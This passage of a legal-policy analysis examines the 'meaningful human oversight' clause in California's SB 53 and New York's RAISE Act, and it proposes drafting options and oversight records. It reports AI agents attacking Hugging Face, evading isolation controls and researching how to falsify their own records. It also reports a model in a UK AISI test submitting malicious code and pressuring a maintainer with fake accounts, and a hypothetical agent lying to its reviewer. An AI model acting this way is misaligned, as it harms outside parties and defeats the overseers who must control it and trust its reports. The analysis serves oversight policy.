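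The oversight clause could treat a company that ignored a sign differently from one that missed it. If an engineer saw that agents were attacking Hugging Face and did nothing, a human was arguably overseeing the attack. No human was overseeing it if nobody saw the sign. OpenAI might therefore prefer, under SB 53's definition, to have ignored the sign. That would be a terrible defense in the nuisance case, because it would show that the company knew of the danger and let it continue.

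The two laws also differ in what they require of the developer. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, quoted Bonta's accusation that OpenAI had tested dangerous models "without proper oversight and safety measures". Bonta is in effect asserting a duty to supervise, which SB 53 doesn't impose. He can win by showing that OpenAI's oversight was inadequate, but inadequate oversight may still be meaningful, so a judgment for the state would not by itself establish that the intrusion satisfied the oversight clause. Evidence about who read which alert would still be very useful to anyone applying the clause later.

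The state wants the court to order the defendants to stop the alleged practices, pay restitution, give up the profits from those practices, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Four hundred such penalties would equal SB 53's maximum of $1 million, which is quite possible if the court counts violations broadly.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognizing when agents depart from their instructions. This reasonably answers the suggestion that OpenAI hid the problem or did nothing about it, but it doesn't address whether anyone was properly watching in July. If anything, other companies' difficulties would make the risk more foreseeable.

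### The same intrusion with other facts

Suppose the intrusion had caused more than $1 billion in property loss, and the risk of such a loss was foreseeable and material. The table below changes one other fact at a time.

| Changed fact | Autonomous-conduct branch | Loss-of-control branch |
|---|---|---|
| None | Applies | Applies |
| An engineer approved the test before it began | Applies | Applies |
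| An engineer read and approved the break-in itself, and a refusal would have stopped it | Does not apply | Applies if the agents had already escaped, but probably not if the engineer let them out |
| An alert described the attack, but nobody opened it | Applies | Applies |
| An engineer read that alert, understood it and let the attack continue | Does not apply | Applies |
| An engineer read an alert and honestly took the activity for part of the test | Depends on what the alert showed | Applies |
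| OpenAI gave the agents internet access and told them to get the scorer's code by any means, then left them alone | Applies | Probably does not apply |

If the loss had been large enough to count as catastrophic and everything else had been the same, OpenAI would have had to report a catastrophic risk that had materialized. On July 20, OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, so it would have had until August 4 to report under California's 15-day deadline, or until about July 23 under a 72-hour deadline like New York's.

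As with the freight company's twelve-step plan, the engineer's approval of the test would count as meaningful human oversight only if the test plan included an attack on Hugging Face.

The honest mistake is the hardest case to judge. If the alert showed only unusual traffic inside OpenAI's network, as the June 27 alert did, the engineer never considered the attack. If it showed agents entering Hugging Face's servers, and the engineer examined the evidence but wrongly concluded that Hugging Face had agreed to take part, a human probably did oversee the attack, though badly.

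OpenAI could contest the loss-of-control column by arguing that it never lost control, because it could have shut the agents down at any time, as it did on July 20. The state has the stronger argument. The statute refers to a model "evading" control, which a model can do before its developer notices, and OpenAI's own report describes agents circumventing controls meant to isolate them. METR also found that agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks.

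In most of these versions, the escape makes the oversight clause unnecessary. The state needs the clause only for the agents that already had internet access and an open-ended instruction.

### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

The AISI incident comes closer to that last case. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute's own account, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The testers had left internet access on and cyber safeguards off, so the model did not have to break out of anything to reach its target. This makes the loss-of-control branch harder to apply.

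The institute says that no harm resulted, and that alone puts the incident outside the definition. The other elements are less certain. Submitting malicious code could be a cyberattack or an attempted one. The fake accounts were deceptive, but pressure without a threat is not normally extortion. Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", but the duty to report deception applies only when a model deceives its developer, and these accounts targeted an outsider. The exclusion for lawful federal activity would not apply to a British institute.

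If the harm had been large enough, a developer would argue that the testers were supervising. They had chosen the task and the model's tools, and the purpose of a test is to observe what a model does. This argument is stronger than the one a customer would have after leaving an agent unattended for a weekend.

But someone can run a test without watching it, just as someone can write an exam without supervising the students who take it. Testers also have a reason not to step in, because interference can spoil the result. A tester was overseeing the model's submission of malicious code if they saw the code beforehand, understood that the project was real and could have stopped the submission, even if they decided not to. They were not overseeing it if they first learned of it from the transcript.

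Suppose instead that a tester closely watched the submission live and could have stopped it, but believed that the project was a harmless copy. The diligent employee who checked falsified supplier records was at least judging a real payment, whereas the tester had no reason to consider whether a real attack should go ahead. The better view is that nobody meaningfully oversaw the real attack, especially if the tester could easily have found out that the project was real.

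A developer should not expect the model to correct that mistake. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often, although it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested. Safety staff who use such results to predict how a model will behave unsupervised therefore have to consider whether a newer model would behave as well if it did not suspect a test.

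## Writing the rule and keeping the record

A regulator or legislature could settle many of these disputes with one well-drafted sentence. Until then, a developer that wants to prove human oversight will depend on records of what the people watching its agents saw and did.

### What the two offices can do

New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act "as needed", according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the office's rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad, but the office can impose penalties only over disclosure statements, which identify a company and its owners. It can fine large developers $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement, according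 to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Attorney General enforces the rest of the act.

The office can also require additional reports, including information after a critical safety incident. It could use this power to ask who saw the harmful act, when they saw it and whether they could have stopped it. Such a rule would not define "meaningful", so a court would have less reason to reject it as a mistaken reading of the statute. But a developer that thinks a human oversaw an attack may never file the incident report that prompts these questions. To close that gap, the office would have to require reports on all very large losses involving a frontier model, regardless of who was supervising. A developer might argue that this exceeds the office's power.

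When Governor Hochul signed the original act, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The later amendments still don't define "meaningful".

California's Office of Emergency Services, by contrast, has no power to make rules about the clause. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the legislature removed a rulemaking power that an earlier version of SB 53 gave the Attorney General. That power concerned only which developers the law covered. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticized the act because it "lacks updateability".

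Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, urged officials to clarify vague terms in the state's AI laws before the laws took effect, to avoid years of litigation and conflicting rulings. That is a good argument for clarifying the oversight clause, which he did not discuss, but in California only the legislature or the courts could clarify it with binding effect.

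Neither New York's office nor California's is known to have proposed a rule or guidance on the clause.

### Four ways to clarify the phrase

A drafter could list criteria, create a presumption, protect specified practices or delete the oversight element. The following sentences illustrate these options, and nobody has officially proposed them.

- **Criteria:** "Human oversight, intervention, or supervision is meaningful only if a person who could stop the model's conduct understood what it was doing or about to do, and considered whether to stop it, before the harm became irreversible."
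- **Presumption:** "A court shall presume that conduct had no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision unless records made at the time show that a person who could stop it opened an accurate description of it and had time to read that description."
- **Safe harbor:** "Conduct has meaningful human oversight if the organization running the model required a trained person to approve every high-risk action, including the actions of any agent that the model directed, and recorded each approval."
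- **Removal:** "Engaging in conduct that is a cyberattack or that, if a human had committed it, would constitute murder, assault, extortion, or theft."

The table applies each sentence to two earlier cases: the engineer who approved forty commands without reading them, and the employee who approved a plan for forty sub-agents, one of which then stole $1.2 billion.

| Option | Forty unread approvals | One approved plan, forty sub-agents |
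|---|---|---|
| Criteria | No meaningful oversight, because the engineer did not understand the commands | No meaningful oversight, because nobody understood what the 23rd sub-agent was doing |
| Presumption | Presumed unsupervised if the engineer never opened the commands or closed them within a second | Presumed unsupervised, because the plan did not describe the theft |
| Safe harbor | Overseen, if the engineer was trained and the company recorded the clicks | Not protected, because nobody had to approve the transfer |
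| Removal | Inside the branch | Inside the branch |

The criteria come closest to the quality reading, but they require a court to decide what somebody understood and considered, often months later and with that person's job at stake. The presumption replaces some of that inquiry with facts a computer can record. It would also tempt companies to keep each request on the screen for thirty seconds, whether or not anyone looks at it.

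A safe harbor gives developers the most certainty, but as drafted here it is the worst of the four. It would protect a company whose trained reviewers approve nearly everything, including dangerous commands like the ones most of Anthropic's testers let through. A better version would protect a company only if its reviewers had recently caught a stated share of planted dangerous commands.

California already has a weaker model in SB 813, a 2026 law that creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), an audit under that law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability if someone later sues over harm from AI. A drafter could treat approved oversight practices the same way, as evidence that a court must consider but may reject.

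Removing the oversight condition would end the argument over whether nominal approval counts as meaningful oversight. The law would also cover cases in which a criminal closely directs an agent. Developers would have to forecast supervised attacks as well as unsupervised ones, but they would file few extra incident reports because the harm threshold would stay the same.

New York's office could probably adopt the criteria by rule, though courts could reject its reading of the statute. It would have more trouble creating a presumption that binds judges in a penalty case, and it couldn't delete words the legislature enacted. California would need a new statute for any of the four options. Criteria backed by a presumption would work best of the four, because the criteria would define what matters and the presumption would give companies a reason to keep the evidence.

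### How developers describe the branch

Large developers have already had to address these risks in their published frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such policies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Every policy in the original 2024 version used capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a company promises to do more about safety.

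The 2025 frameworks show how this works for cyberattacks. OpenAI's April Preparedness Framework defined its highest cybersecurity threshold partly as a model's ability to develop working attacks on many well-defended systems "without human intervention". Meta's framework described an attack, automated from start to finish, that takes over a well-protected corporate network. Google DeepMind's September framework had separate thresholds for help with cyberattacks and for models that might undermine human control. xAI grouped its risks under malicious use and loss of control, and Anthropic's framework for SB 53 covered cyberattacks, sabotage and loss of control.

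These descriptions fit the weapons and loss-of-control branches fairly well but the autonomous-conduct branch less well. An obedient agent that steals while its user is on holiday is neither a criminal's tool nor a model escaping control. None of the companies made theft or extortion a main heading.

A capability threshold also shows only what a model could do alone, while the clause concerns whether anyone was overseeing it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that its upcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and that the company paused some internal work until it had stronger controls. OpenAI must still estimate how often people will not be watching the model.

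A developer could publish that estimate in its framework, stating how many customers it expects to turn approvals off, how much credit it gives to those who leave them on, and which tests support the figure. Some companies may already have moved toward this, since the law requires large developers to review their frameworks every year. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after the Hugging Face attack.

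### Records that would show real oversight

A useful record would let an outsider reconstruct the decision. Many companies can already produce a log entry that reads "approved, 14:04" next to an employee's name, but that proves only that someone clicked.

| Record | What it helps to show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the screen at the moment of approval, and of any file the reviewer opened | What information the reviewer had | The reviewer may not have read it |
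| The times at which the request appeared, the reviewer opened it and the reviewer answered | Whether there was time to read it | The window may have stayed open during lunch |
| The reviewer's permissions that day, and the latest test of the stop command | Whether a refusal would have worked | A manager may have discouraged refusals |
| Past refusals, with reasons | Whether the reviewer exercised judgment | A careful reviewer refuses little if the proposals are good |
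| Results on planted dangerous commands | How often the reviewer catches them | The reviewer may recognize the tests |
| A map from each sub-agent's actions to the person, if any, who saw them | Which parts of an agent chain had human oversight | One name at the top may hide forty unwatched agents |
| Changes to approval settings, and alerts opened or ignored | When supervision stopped | The agent may have suppressed an alert |

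Suppose the 23rd sub-agent's request had gone to the employee, and the record showed that the employee saw the exchange's name and the amount on screen, read for two minutes, and typed, "Is this account really our client's?" The agent lied in its answer, and the employee approved the request. The company would have good evidence of oversight, even though the employee made a terrible mistake. If the company hadn't recorded the question and what was on the screen, it would have only the employee's name and the time of approval.

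A company needs to plant many commands to measure a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 18 out of 20, the measured rate is 90%, but the result is consistent with a true rate from about 68% to 99%. The company could combine results across a team for a better estimate, but it would then learn less about the particular person who approved an attack.

A company should keep oversight records on a system that its agents cannot reach, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face researched ways to falsify their own records. It should also decide in advance who will preserve the records, because a developer's customers will often hold the only copy. Some customers pay for services under which the developer stores none of their data. A contract can require the customer to keep the logs after an incident and share them.

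GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent research and from disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators. It argues that current reporting rules do not reliably lead to independent investigations. Good internal records would help such an investigation, but only if someone outside the company can ask for them.

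### Who has to prove it

In a California penalty case, the Evidence Code requires each party to prove the facts essential to its claim, normally by showing that they are more likely true than not. The state therefore has to prove that there was no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision in an office that its investigators never saw.

If the log shows that a 300-line script was on the screen for one second, a judge can infer that nobody read it. The developer will then need evidence of its own to avoid losing on that point, even though the formal burden of proof has not moved. Under the Evidence Code, weak evidence should also be viewed with distrust if the party offering it could have produced something stronger. An executive's general description of the company's review process would invite that distrust if the company withheld the logs.

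Missing logs are a harder problem. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), the US Supreme Court held that when an employer had not kept proper records of working hours, and workers offered reasonable evidence of their hours, the employer had to rebut it. California's Attorney General could ask for similar treatment, but federal law had required that employer to keep the records, while SB 53 does not require oversight logs. Its five-year retention rule covers only information that a developer has redacted from its published documents.

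A new statute could change this by creating a presumption, and its drafter would have to choose between two kinds found in California law. The first disappears once the developer offers enough evidence to support a contrary finding. The second shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who would then lose if the evidence were evenly balanced. The first is enough when the developer holds the logs. The second would be unfair to a developer whose customer holds the logs and refuses to hand them over.

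### The token human

The main criticism of the clause is that it rewards a company for putting a token human in the process. If one click counts as oversight, a company can keep a billion-dollar theft outside the branch by employing someone to click, and that person then becomes the obvious one to blame.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this second danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a human operator with little control over an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, protecting the system and its makers. Her examples included the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. After both, people stressed the operators' errors even though the machines had given the operators confusing information.

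The Tempe crash had a similar legal outcome. Prosecutors charged the test car's operator but not Uber, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She is an imperfect example because she could have braked if she had been watching the road, but Uber's choices also contributed to the crash.

California's AB 316 might give companies more reason to use a token human overseer. Since January 2026 it has barred defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, as Curl notes, but it still lets them present evidence that another person was at fault. A company that can't blame its AI agent may therefore want an employee, or a customer's employee, to blame instead.

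A strict reading of "meaningful" removes much of the reward under SB 53 for nominal oversight. If unread approvals don't count, a developer can't avoid this part of the law by having someone click through them. The strict reading also helps the person clicking. An engineer who was given a file name and two seconds to respond was not overseeing the agent, and a court that says so has identified a failure in how the company arranged the work.

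This reply is good but incomplete, because a company may still gain from the uncertainty. It can decline to report, argue later that the clicks were meaningful, and risk a penalty of at most $1 million for that violation in California. That is a tenth of one percent of the smallest property loss that the branch covers. A demanding reading could also lead companies to make engineers sign a statement that they have read every command, which would make them easier to blame. A worker's best protection against this is a record that includes copies of the screen and the time allowed, since a record with only a name on it mostly protects the employer.

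Deleting the oversight element would remove the reward completely, but companies would still have reasons to blame individuals in lawsuits for damages. SB 53 doesn't decide who pays for the harm, so no change to the clause can fix that part of the problem Elish describes.

### Proposals to amend SB 53

In August 2026, OpenAI asked for the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. According to Constantin, it defined such incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development. As far as the published accounts show, the request did not address the clause. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported an expert's view that the request might help OpenAI keep its lead, because smaller competitors would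 find the safeguards harder to afford.

OpenAI's definition would nevertheless have made the clause less important. The definition has no oversight element and no billion-dollar threshold, so the Hugging Face intrusion would have qualified regardless of human oversight. A legislature that wants such events reported could use a similar definition for incident reports without changing the meaning of "catastrophic risk".

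Governor Newsom's September order took a similar approach. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) asked for recommendations by November 16 on four possible changes: placing independent verifiers inside large developers' laboratories, having them check safety documents, requiring a "kill switch", and widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include more losses of control. The order did not mention the oversight clause or give any agency the power to define it.

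The state released the recommendations on November 18. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development, wider incident reporting and state authority to order an emergency shutdown. It also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. The announcement does not mention the clause either.

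Some of these proposals would still affect how people apply the standard. Independent verifiers could challenge a company's claim that its agents are supervised by testing whether its reviewers notice planted commands. A kill switch would let somebody stop a model, but under the quality reading it is not oversight if nobody considered using it. The state's shutdown authority is not oversight in that case either, since otherwise every model in California would count as overseen by a human.

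Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). California bills usually take effect the following January, and Moses notes that an urgent bill needs a two-thirds vote. Without an urgent bill, developers would probably work under SB 53's present wording until 2028, and a new law might leave the clause unchanged.
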